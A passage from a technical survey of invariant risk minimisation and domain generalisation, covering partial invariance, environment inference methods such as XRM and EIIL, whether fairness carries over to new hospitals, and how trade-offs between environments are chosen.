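Environments that share most weights probably also share the weight on x_i, especially if x_i is more stable than the other inputs. The probability that this holds for one environment is at least p. The exponent N appears because a single environment in the group with a different weight on x_i can make x_i look unstable.

The theorem also assumes a training environment in which only x_1 and x_i matter. The proof works only if this environment belongs to the group, which is possible only if the reference has at most δ nonzero weights besides those of x_1 and x_i.

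### How many environments the theory requires

Theorem 2 covers a more realistic case, in which the observed inputs are mixtures of the causes and of spurious features. The group must then contain more than d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of observed inputs and r is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of separate features it keeps. To obtain a group of this size from randomly drawn environments, the total number of training environments has to exceed

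(1/γ) · (d − r + d/r) · log(1/ε)

Here γ is a lower bound on the chance that a random environment is close to the reference, and ε is the accepted chance of ending up with too few. (The formula in the paper for γ uses 1/(αk) where the proof calls for 1 − 1/(αk), which makes close environments look more common than they are.)

These requirements are very large even for a small problem. With 12 causes, two possible weights for x_i, four for each of the other unstable inputs, and δ = 4, about one environment in 100 passes the oracle and shares the reference weight on x_i. If there are 12 observed inputs and the representation has rank 2, the group needs at least 17 members, and the formula requires nearly 5,000 training environments. For a group of 17, Theorem 1 then guarantees a probability of only about 1%. A stricter oracle with δ = 2 raises the guarantee to 17% but requires about 230,000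 environments.

Choraria and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case number of environments is infeasible, but they expect the practical method to need far fewer because IRM can sometimes find the right invariances from just two. The theorems are therefore more useful for explaining the trade-off between strict and loose groups than for justifying any particular application.

They also remark that ERM would probably beat both full and partial invariance in the simplified model behind Theorem 1. All the inputs in that model are causes, so ERM cannot rely on a spurious feature. Suppose the weight on x_2 is 1 in half the environments and 3 in the others. ERM uses a weight of 2, which adds 1 to the risk in every environment. IRM uses 0, which adds 1 where the weight is 1 and 9 where it is 3. The case for invariance depends on data such as images and text, where a model must learn the causal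 features from the data and ERM may pick up spurious ones instead.

### Two ways to use a group

The practical method replaces the oracle with contextual information, such as dates or image tags. It chooses a group whose average distance from the reference is below the average for all training environments. Without such information, the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of environments. For example, six decades of data can form 63 groups, but only six are unbroken periods that end with the latest decade.

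The training problem has two versions:

minimise, over Φ and w, the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the environments in E_1

subject to: w is the best classifier on Φ in every environment in E_2

In the "partitioning" version, E_1 and E_2 are both the chosen group, and training ignores all other data. In the "conditioning" version, E_1 contains all the training environments and only E_2 is the group. Conditioning uses more data, which matters for large networks.

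But conditioning can discard the input that grouping was meant to keep. In the example with the changing sign, suppose both signs supply equal amounts of data at the same noise levels, and the constraint applies only where c is +1. Both x1 and x1 + x2 satisfy the constraint, but averaged over all the data, x1 has a risk of 2σ² and x1 + x2 has a risk of 3σ², because its risk is so high where c is −1. Conditioning therefore selects x1, as full IRM does.

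### Gains from grouping and gains from invariance

Choraria and colleagues also trained ERM on the chosen groups, so readers can separate the effect of grouping from that of invariance. The table compares ERM and IRM trained on all the training data with ERM and the partitioning version of IRM trained on a group. Brackets give the spread over repeated runs.

| Task | ERM, all data | ERM, group | IRM, all data | IRM, group |
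|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, average error | 0.475 (0.000) | 0.431 (0.000) | 0.522 (0.015) | 0.427 (0.009) |
| House prices, error in worst decade | 1.037 (0.000) | 0.963 (0.000) | 1.129 (0.038) | 0.873 (0.024) |
| Cats and dogs, average accuracy | 62.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 72.9% |
| Entity recognition, accuracy | 80.0% (1.2) | 80.4% (1.6) | 79.5% (0.5) | 80.7% (0.5) |
| Venue of a paper, accuracy | 86.2% (0.8) | 87.5% (1.4) | 84.6% (1.3) | 88.2% (1.6) |

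In the house-price task, a linear model predicts prices from 32 numerical features. The training environments are the six decades of construction from 1910 to 1970, and the test environments are the four decades from 1970 to 2010. The group consists of houses built from 1930 onwards.

Grouped IRM has an average error 0.048 lower than ERM trained on all six decades. ERM achieves 0.044 of this reduction when the two oldest decades are dropped, without any invariance penalty. The remaining 0.004 is smaller than the spread between runs. The penalty helps more on the worst decade, where it accounts for 0.090 of the total reduction of 0.164, and dropping the old data accounts for the other 0.074.

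Grouping therefore improved both average and worst error here. However, the spread covers only differences between random seeds on the same houses, and a single test decade determines the worst error. The paper reports that an intermediate group works best for both ERM and IRM, but it does not explain how to find the best starting year without test data. Conditioning gave errors of 0.490 and 1.035, much worse than partitioning.

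The image task uses MetaShift, a collection of photographs tagged by context, such as "cat on a rug". Two contexts count as close if they share many photographs. The task was to tell cats from dogs. The test dogs were on shelves, and the training dogs came from contexts at one of four distances from the shelf context. Grouping raised IRM's accuracy from 75.7% to 96.0% at the shortest distance and from 47.7% to 81.7% at the next. It lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 48.7% at the third and from 68.7% to 65.0% at the longest. The paper states that grouping tends to help more when the training and test data are further apart, but here it helped only at the two shortest distances. Three runs per setting, with spreads of up to 31 percentage points, are too few to establish either pattern.

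The entity recognition task was to label terms in computer science papers by type, such as method or material. The models trained either on papers from 1980 to 2009 or on only the most recent of these, and were tested on papers from 2010 to 2016. Conditioning gave the best result, 81.2%, but ERM on all the data reached 80.0%, and the spreads are around one point. The last task, deciding which of two conferences published a paper, shows a larger gain from grouping for IRM, but grouped ERM comes within a point of grouped IRM.

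IRM trained on all the data does worse than ERM in every row except images. Much of IRM's gain from grouping therefore comes from recovering performance it lost when invariance was required across all environments. When both methods use the group, IRM does better in every row, but only the difference in the worst decade is clearly larger than the spread between runs.

### What grouping costs

IRM is designed to keep the worst-case risk low over all possible environments. Partial invariance gives this up, so a user who picks the wrong group of environments can do much worse than with full invariance.

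Grouping also leaves less data for each model, which can hurt the groups that a fairness criterion is meant to protect. Choraria and colleagues tested this on images of cats and dogs taken indoors and outdoors. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up 12% or 1% of the 1,700 training images, while the test set was balanced.

With 12% of the data, ordinary ERM reached 72.2% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. Training ERM on groups lowered this to between 52.6% and 62.3%, depending on how many images from outside the group it could use. Grouping raised IRM's worst accuracy from 33.6% to between 51.8% and 60.4%, still below ordinary ERM. With 1% of the data, the worst accuracy was 50.9% for ordinary IRM and between 34.1% and 52.5% for grouped IRM. Choraria and colleagues recommend ordinary IRM or ERM when data are this scarce.

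The right group size is hard to judge for the same reason. Zhao points out that in worst-case training, overly coarse groups can hide failures, while groups that are too small give noisy estimates and make overfitting more likely.

### Choosing the group

Later research on data that change over time offers more systematic ways to choose how far back to go. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares each candidate period with every shorter recent period and uses the longest one with no significant shift detected. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives past data different weights, with pooling all the data and using only the latest data as the two extremes. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) smooths the sequence of observations with wavelets, a standard tool for separating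 signal from noise, without choosing an explicit period or needing to know in advance how fast the data change.

Methods like these could replace the hand-picked starting year in the house-price experiment. They suit ERM well but an invariance penalty less well, because a period without detectable shifts, like a group whose members all share one noise level, gives the penalty little variation for exposing spurious features. Dates and tags cannot show whether two environments are alike in how the causes work or in their spurious relations.

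Another approach is to learn several invariances at once. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, a network with several specialised parts, to learn features that are stable within subsets of environments. In its example with four environments, the input X1 equals the label in two of them, and the input X2 equals the label in the other two. A single representation that has the same distribution for a given label in all four environments must suppress at least one of these inputs. Separate representations for the two subsets can keep both.

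### Splitting data to make environments differ

A different line of research creates environments that differ from each other as much as possible. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, start with pooled data with no record of their source. They show that adding environments can shrink but never enlarge the set of features that look invariant, and that a new environment helps only if it breaks a relation that was stable across the earlier ones.

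One example is a set of cat and dog photographs with two spurious features, the background and the photographer's signature. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. The signature "Irma" appears mostly on photographs of cats in one environment and mostly on photographs of dogs in the other. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is spurious, but it doesn't show this for the background, because the background has the same relation to the label in both. If each environment is split into typical and exceptional photographs, the relation between background and label reverses from one group to the other, so an invariance penalty can reject the background too.

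The method alternates between two steps. The first sorts the examples into clusters that differ in how the unstable features relate to the outcome. The second learns which features are stable across those clusters and passes the rest back to the first step. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues measured errors in ten test environments where a spurious correlation varied in strength and direction:

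| Method | Mean error | Standard deviation of errors | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.108 | 0.608 |
| IRM with the true environment labels | 0.456 | 0.015 | 0.472 |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation | 0.449 | 0.010 | 0.465 |

Risk and equality improve together because the simulation has the same noise in every environment, and ERM's errors differ mainly because it relies on the spurious feature. The method works only with features that are already separate variables, so it does not apply directly to images. Liu and colleagues also have no proof that the clustering step converges.

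Heterogeneous risk minimisation and partial invariance would both benefit from the same split in the example with the changing sign. The former would require invariance between the two signs and discard x2, while partial invariance requires it only within each sign and keeps x2. Discarding x2 is right if nobody can tell which sign applies in a new environment, but otherwise it wastes useful information. Liu and colleagues assume that the stable features contain all the information the inputs carry about the outcome, which is false in this example.

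In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) developed a version for neural networks called cross-risk minimisation (XRM). It trains two networks on separate random halves of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example it has not trained on, XRM may relabel the example with that wrong answer before the other network trains on it. This pushes both networks towards the easy, usually spurious, patterns. After training, the examples that at least one network gets wrong form one environment, and the rest form the other.

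XRM does not need human labels for environments, whereas earlier methods such as EIIL needed them for validation. Pezeshki and colleagues combined XRM with group DRO on seven datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 61.6% without environment labels, 70.1% with human labels and 78.1% with XRM. The lead over human labels comes entirely from a version of Coloured MNIST, where accuracy was 10.1% with human labels and 69.7% with XRM. On the other six datasets, XRM still nearly matched human labels, averaging 79.5% compared with 80.1%.

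Recent work again uses some labels. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much more each training example resembles the average of its own class than that of the other class, and split the data at the median. They then train for invariance between the two halves and refit the network's last layer on validation data with group labels. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes another method, ZIN, which learns to assign examples to environments from auxiliary information.

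## Whether fairness carries over to new environments

A predictor can have equal error rates for two demographic groups in one hospital and very different rates in another. Invariant training has improved both accuracy and fairness in new environments when a single spurious feature harmed both. But in a study of several thousand chest X-ray models, a small gap between groups at the training hospital was often a poor predictor of the gap elsewhere.

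### Fair at home, unfair elsewhere

Risks that are equal across the training environments may not stay equal in new environments. In the linear example with one cause and one effect, predicting y by the effect x3 has a risk of 1 in both training environments. If the noise in x3 has variance 100 instead of 1 in a new environment, the risk is 100.

Most experiments compare demographic groups within each environment, such as young and old patients at one hospital, and measure the gap between them in a new environment. Each group in each hospital then counts as a separate environment.

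Suppose a model that detects an illness in chest X-rays misses 10% of ill patients in both age groups, young and old, at the training hospital. For young patients it relies on the lungs. For old patients it relies on a mark left by portable scanners, which the hospital used for the 90% of ill old patients who were too frail to leave their beds. A second hospital uses portable scanners for only 40% of its ill old patients, so the model misses the other 60%. It still misses only 10% of the ill young patients, so the gap between the groups grows from zero to 50 percentage points. Another model relies on the lungs for everyone and misses 10% of ill young patients and 15% of ill old patients at both hospitals. It is less fair than the first model at the training hospital but much fairer at the second.

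Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, split the gap at a new site into three parts:

gap at the new site = gap at home + (rise in group 1's error rate) − (rise in group 2's error rate)

For any model, the gap between two groups' error rates in a new environment equals the gap in the training environment plus the difference between the changes in the two groups' error rates. Making a model fair in the training environment controls only the first of these terms. In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford was about equally likely to declare ill women and ill men healthy, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points.

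### Toxic comments

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) tested IRMv1 on reader comments from news sites. Human annotators labelled 28% of the comments about black people as toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a mention of black people as a sign of toxicity, and will then flag harmless comments about them.

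Adragna and colleagues exaggerated this link by resampling the comments. Half the comments in each environment were toxic, and half were about a given group. In the two training environments, 80% and 90% of the comments were either toxic and about the group or harmless and not about it, compared with only 10% in the test environment. Coloured MNIST uses the same percentages for how often colour matches the label.

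The main fairness measure was the equalised odds gap, which is the average of the differences in false positive rate and false negative rate between comments about the group and other comments. The table gives percentages for a logistic regression trained by each method. Training accuracy was measured on held-out comments from the training environments.

| Group | Training accuracy: ERM | Training accuracy: IRM | Test accuracy: ERM | Test accuracy: IRM | Test gap: ERM | Test gap: IRM |
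|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

For the first three groups, IRM improved both accuracy and fairness on the test data. For the fourth it made little difference to either.

The two improvements are really one result, because of how the environments were built. Let a be a classifier's accuracy on comments that follow the pattern and m its accuracy on comments that break it. If only the proportions of the different kinds of comment change, then

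training accuracy = 0.85·a + 0.15·m

test accuracy = 0.10·a + 0.90·m

equalised odds gap = a − m = (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 0.75

For ERM on comments about black people, the last line gives (85.3 − 48.2)/0.75 = 49.5, and the reported gap is 49.6. The formula comes within 1.3 points of the reported gap in all eight cases, so the fairness figures add almost no evidence beyond the accuracy figures. They also imply that ERM was about as unfair in the training environments, where its accuracy was over 80%. The unfairness therefore existed before the shift, but it reduced accuracy more afterward.

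The study also reports demographic parity, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of comments about the group as of other comments. IRM reduced the difference between these shares from 10.3 to 2.4 percentage points for comments about black people and raised it from 2.3 to 4.3 for comments about LGBTQ people. These differences are a poor measure of quality because a perfect classifier would have a difference of 80 points in the test environment, where 10% of the comments about the group and 90% of the others are toxic.

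IRM did not fully remove the shortcut. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier that did not use the mention could reach 80% test accuracy, compared with the 57% to 63% that IRM reached. When they added an explicit indicator of whether a comment is about the group to the input, test accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points for ERM and by 2 to 6 for IRM, so IRM still relied on the mention, but less than ERM did.

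IRM probably used comment length instead. When the researchers represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, which grows with length, IRM reached 62.3% accuracy on the test data. With the average of the same vectors, which hides length, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Length does not cause toxicity, and it would be a poor guide on a platform that limits post length. The results are also optimistic because the researchers chose the settings for both methods partly by accuracy on the test environment.

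### Environments inferred from mistakes

The toxicity study needed to know which comments were about which group. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, dropped this requirement. Their method, EIIL, works in three steps:

1. Train a reference classifier, usually by ERM.
2. Keep it fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
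3. Train a new model on these environments, with IRMv1 or worst-case training.

In Coloured MNIST, the reference classifier relies on colour. The most damaging split puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in both environments, but in opposite directions, while shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both. The relationship between colour and label differs much less between the original environments. EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM.

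The same mechanism explains when EIIL fails. If fewer than 10% of the labels are wrong, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference classifier learns shape. Splitting the data by its mistakes then makes shape look unstable and colour look stable, so the invariant model drops shape, the feature it should keep. Creager and colleagues found that ERM does well in this case and EIIL does badly. EIIL therefore depends on the reference classifier relying on the spurious feature, which here is colour.

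To test fairness, Creager and colleagues altered US census records from 1994, in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the altered training data, 94% of the men and 6% of the women were high earners, and in the test data these shares were reversed. Test accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 61.3% for adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) and 78.8% for EIIL. ARL is related to worst-case training and needs no group labels. EIIL's scores were also better calibrated than ARL's on the test data. Creager and colleagues take this as a sign of group sufficiency, since the shift was in the correlation between group and income. As in the toxicity study, they used the test distribution to help select the settings.

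Two more experiments measured accuracy in the worst-off group. One used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water and land, and the other used a version of the news comments without exaggerated correlations.

| Data | Measure | ERM | EIIL | Worst-case training with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Average accuracy | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Birds | Worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
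| Comments | Average accuracy | 92.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Comments | Worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On the bird photographs, EIIL lowered average accuracy by 0.4 and 1.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 18.4 and 5.4 points. Relying on the shortcut hurts accuracy less here than in the altered census data, because the background matches the bird in about half of the test photographs, whereas the link between sex and income holds for only 6% of the census test records.

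### Bounds on unfairness in an unseen environment

Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, worked out how much error and unfairness a model can have in an environment that supplied no training data. They measure unfairness by average scores. Among people with the same true label, they take the difference between the two groups' average scores, then add the differences for the two labels. Their Theorem 3 is

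unfairness in the new environment ≤ average unfairness in training + √2 · D_new + √2 · D_train

D_new measures how far the new environment's inputs are from those of the nearest training environment. It is a sum of four distances, one for each combination of label and group. D_train is the same sum for the two training environments that differ most, but computed on the model's learned features. Each distance runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (distributions that do not overlap). Theorem 1 bounds the error in the same way.

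Training can reduce the first term with a fairness penalty and the third by matching the features of each label and group across training environments. It cannot reduce D_new, which depends on unseen data and on the raw inputs. D_new was close to zero in the toxicity experiment because every environment drew each kind of comment from the same pool, but it may be large in practice. Unfairness by this definition cannot exceed 2, and D_new alone raises the bound above 2 once the four distances average more than about 0.35. Networks have been found to use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut for predicting disease, which suggests that hospitals' images are quite easy to tell apart. If so, D_new would be large enough that the bound gives no guarantee of fairness at a new hospital.

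Pham and colleagues also prove that fairness transfers perfectly if, for each combination of label and group, the features have the same distribution in all training environments. Like the guarantee for worst-case training, this result covers only mixtures of the training environments. For accuracy to transfer perfectly, each label must also be equally common in every environment.

Matching the distribution of features across environments without regard to the label can force a classifier to make errors. Suppose 10% of patients are ill in one hospital and 40% in another. If the features have the same overall distribution in both, any classifier flags the same share of patients in each, so its error rates in the two hospitals must add up to at least 30%. Pham and colleagues prove a general version of this limit in their Theorem 2.

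Their training method matches features within each label, and within each combination of label and group. It first trains a network to translate images from one environment's style to another's, then penalises the model if an image and its translation get different features. They tested it on X-rays from a single hospital in Boston. For enlarged hearts, the environments were four age bands, three for training and one for testing, and the groups were women and men. For fluid in the lungs, the environments were images rotated by different angles. The method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than ERM, IRM, worst-case training and several others, all trained with the same fairness penalty. The other methods' fairness in the training environments did not carry over well. A new age band is a real shift, but a milder test than a new hospital.

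Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Fair Domain Generalization* that the bound covers only two labels and two groups, and that equal average scores do not guarantee equal error rates. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of the other group scores 1.0 and half scores 0.2, the averages are the same, but a threshold of 0.5 flags the whole first group and only half of the second. Their own bounds handle more labels and groups and apply to the predictions themselves, but still contain a term that depends on the unseen environment and another that can become very large if one group is rare.

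The experiments separate the effect of invariance from that of a fairness penalty. The data were celebrity photographs, facial expressions and toxic comments. For facial expressions, the environments were age groups, and the experiments compared fairness between perceived races. The table gives accuracy in the unseen environment, followed by the equalised odds gap, both in per cent.

| Training | Celebrities | Expressions | Comments |
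|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8 / 14.2 | 62.8 / 15.0 | 82.4 / 17.8 |
| ERM with invariance | 89.6 / 13.5 | 69.8 / 15.2 | 87.4 / 18.8 |
| ERM with a fairness penalty | 79.4 / 13.8 | 59.4 / 14.8 | 81.4 / 15.5 |
| Both | 88.7 / 8.2 | 68.9 / 8.4 | 86.3 / 9.7 |

Invariance alone raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points and left the fairness gap almost unchanged. The fairness penalty alone lowered accuracy and did little to reduce the gap. Together they cut the gap by 6 to 8 points and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Lian and colleagues appear to have used results from the test environment to choose the balance between accuracy and fairness, which favours the two versions where that balance can be adjusted. This cannot explain why invariance alone failed to improve fairness. The likely reason is that invariance removes features that differ between environments, and those need not be the features that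 harm one group more than another.

### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from medicine. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients by age, race and sex, six training methods and a range of settings. They tested the models on images from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante and Hanoi. They measured fairness by the gap between two groups in how often the model missed illness.

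On data from the environment where the models were trained, ordinary training left gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Several methods, including worst-case training and domain-adversarial training (DANN), closed most of the gaps with little loss of overall performance. In DANN, a second network learns to predict the patient's group from the model's features, while the model learns features that make this prediction fail. But in recognising X-rays without disease, models with smaller gaps in missed illness had larger gaps in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

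Models that performed well in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was negative in five, weakly positive in three and at least 0.5 in the other eight. It ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs with patients grouped by sex and race. Where the correlation was negative, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

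Someone choosing a model for a new hospital needs a rule that uses only data from the original hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight such rules in 42 combinations of test dataset, task and grouping, after discarding models with poor overall performance. Two of the rules chose the model whose features contain the least information about the patient's group. On average, these two led to smaller fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Of the six training methods, DANN, which removes group information from the features, had the smallest average gap at new sites.

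This fits the portable scanner example, where the first model applies one rule to young patients and another to old patients. A model that cannot infer a patient's age from the image cannot use a shortcut for old patients alone.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than its p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. The rank test cannot produce a p-value that small from two sets of 42 results. The value seems to come from 1,000 random resamples of those results, and more resamples would make it even smaller. Only the Boston and Stanford data record race, so the findings on race rest on a single external site.

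Removing group information also has a built-in limit. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that doing so can create new bias. One of its experiments deletes half of the images of ill women from a set of X-rays, after which 20.5% of the women's test images and 30.9% of the men's show fluid in the lungs. If the features contained no information about sex, any classifier built on them would flag the same share of women and men. With a true positive rate t and a false positive rate u that are the same for both sexes, this means

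0.205·t + 0.795·u = 0.309·t + 0.691·u

which holds only if t = u, so that the classifier flags ill and healthy patients equally often. A useful classifier must therefore have unequal error rates. The deletion affected training and test data alike, so the experiment concerns bias at home and does not test a new hospital.

Removing information about the group separately among ill and healthy patients avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues tried a version of DANN that does so, but plain DANN had the smallest average fairness gap in new environments. Their models only reduced the information about the group and did not remove all of it. They also caution that sex or race can be medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer, and that a model should then use it in proportion to its true effect.

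### Later tests across hospitals

More recent studies often measure either invariance or fairness at a new hospital, but not the effect of one on the other. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations under Systematic Distribution Shift*, trained models on patient records from three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth. Their method combines an IRM-style penalty with a network trained to predict the hospital from the features. At the fourth hospital, a patient with the outcome had an 84.2% chance of scoring higher than one without it, compared with 81.9% under ordinary training. The calibration error fell from 0.055 to 0.039, and performance at the training hospitals did not drop. These results support using invariance to improve accuracy and calibration together, but the study does not compare demographic groups.

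*An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* (2026) describes a model that estimates heart function from chest scans. Its performance across groups followed a similar pattern at a second institution, and at both it did best for men and for people over 65. An audit at the first institution therefore correctly indicated which patients the model would serve best at the second, though results from one model cannot show whether a fairer model would have remained fairer there.

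Such checks are still uncommon. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that read fetal ultrasound images. Only 27 tested the model at a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared accuracy across groups of mothers, and five found significant gaps of more than five points. None had set a fairness threshold in advance.

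The loss of accuracy in a new environment can alone decide whether a model is worth using. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026), AI models were right 82.9% of the time in the country or city where their developers built them, compared with 77.3% for human practitioners. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1% of the time and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

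### When accuracy and fairness improve together

Across the studies, invariance can improve both accuracy and fairness when the feature it removes misleads the model in the new environment, and misleads it more for one group than for another. Mentions of a group in the toxicity study and sex in the altered census data are features of this kind. Both experiments reversed the correlation completely, so accuracy and fairness align as strongly as they can. With a milder shift, as in the bird photographs, the worst-off group gains while average accuracy falls slightly. If the unstable feature affects all groups about equally, invariance may improve only accuracy, as in the results of Lian and colleagues.

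The studies also use different measures of fairness, and fairness can carry over by one measure but not by another. Adragna et al., Pham et al. and Lian et al. use forms of equalised odds, Yang et al. use one of its two error rates, and Creager et al. use worst-group accuracy and calibration. Li and Zhang prove that FAIRM stays calibrated in unseen environments under their diversity condition, but their result does not cover equalised odds.

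Suppose that 20% of women and 20% of men are ill at the training hospital, and that a classifier flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in both sexes. Half of the flagged patients of each sex are then ill. At a new hospital, 50% of the women and 20% of the men are ill, but ill and healthy patients look the same as before. The classifier's error rates do not change, so equalised odds still holds, and the overall error rate is still 20% for both sexes. But 80% of the flagged women are now ill, compared with 50% of the flagged men. Fairness therefore carries over when measured by error rates, but not when measured by the share of flagged patients who are ill.

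## How a balance is chosen

Training can discard a predictor that does worse than another in every environment, but many predictors usually remain, and choosing among them is partly a value judgement. In REx and IRM, the choice depends on settings that nobody can check against an environment with no data. More explicit rules include limiting the risk in a chosen share of environments and giving each environment the same share of its possible improvement. Both rules depend on how someone defines an environment. Training can also fail to reach any of the sensible compromises, which is a purely technical problem.

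### The frontier

A predictor has one risk in each environment, and the list of these numbers is its risk vector. In the earlier example with slopes 1 and 3, the rule f(x) = bx has the risk vector

( (b − 1)² + 1, (b − 3)² + 9 )

The vectors for all values of b form a curve. The part from b = 1 to b = 3 is the Pareto frontier, where lowering one risk always raises the other.

Minimising a weighted sum of the risks selects a point on the frontier. With weight w on environment 1 and 1 − w on environment 2, the minimum is at b = 3 − 2w, so varying w from 0 to 1 reaches the whole frontier. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) shows that varying the weights also reaches the whole frontier for any convex loss if the class of predictors is convex, under mild technical conditions. The average of two predictors then has a risk in each environment no higher than the average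 of their two risks, so the frontier has no inward curves containing points that weighted sums cannot select.

Subtracting each environment's lowest achievable risk before taking a weighted sum shifts the sum by a constant, so the minimizer stays the same. With a weighted maximum, the subtraction can change the minimizer, which is why the worst risk and the worst regret led to different slopes. Wegel and colleagues prefer to combine regrets so that the noisiest environment does not determine the result.

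### What each setting does

Users of REx and IRM choose a setting rather than directly choosing a point on the frontier, and changing that setting can move the predictor along the frontier or off it. The table shows the effect for the two-slope example with equal amounts of data.

| Setting | Range on the frontier | Beyond that range |
|---|---|---|
| β, the weight of the variance penalty in V-REx | from 0 to 1/2, b rises from 2 to 3 | b rises towards 4 |
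| λ_min, the lowest weight allowed in MM-REx | from 1/2 down to 0, b rises from 2 to 3 | b reaches 4 at −1/2 |
| λ, the weight of the gradient penalty in IRMv1 | from 0 to 1/4, b falls from 2 to 1 | b falls towards 0 |

V-REx and IRMv1 both start from the ERM solution, b = 2. Raising β in V-REx improves predictions in environment 2, which has the higher risk, while raising λ in IRMv1 shrinks the slope and improves predictions in environment 1. Beyond the range in the middle column, each penalty makes predictions worse in both environments.

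With two groups, each environment gets its own best rule, and the risks are 1 and 9. No single shared rule can achieve both, but using separate rules requires knowing which environment a new example comes from.

A value of β can be the right choice even if it produces a rule off the frontier. In the earlier model where equal risks select the cause of the outcome, the causal rule is off the frontier for the training environments. The best β in that model is zero if new environments resemble the training ones and unlimited if they differ enough. The training data are the same in both cases, so a user cannot choose β from them alone. A user with labelled data from the new environment could tune β on them, but could also train on them directly.

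### Tuning without the test environment

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed suite and compared three ways to choose settings. The first holds back some examples from every training environment and picks the model that is most accurate on them, which assumes that the test environment is similar to the training environments. The second holds back one whole training environment at a time, which assumes that training and test environments are drawn from one population. The third uses labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison but do not regard it as a valid benchmark.

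The study trained 45,900 networks across nine methods and seven image datasets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the choice of test environment.

| Data used to choose settings | Coloured MNIST: ERM | Coloured MNIST: IRM | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| A whole training environment | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
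| The test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM's large advantage on Coloured MNIST appears only when researchers use the test environment to choose the settings. The reason is clearest when the test environment is the one with reversed colours. In the other two, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so a network that relies on colour gets a better validation score. Holding back a whole environment for validation does not solve this, because Coloured MNIST has only three. With one used for testing and another for validation, only one is left for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

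No method beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Such a rule needs its own assumption about how the test environment relates to the training ones, and no one can test that assumption in advance.

### When training misses its target

Training may not produce the right balance even when people agree on what it is. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) distinguish two causes in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*. They study the frontier between average loss and the size of an invariance penalty, rather than the frontier between environments.

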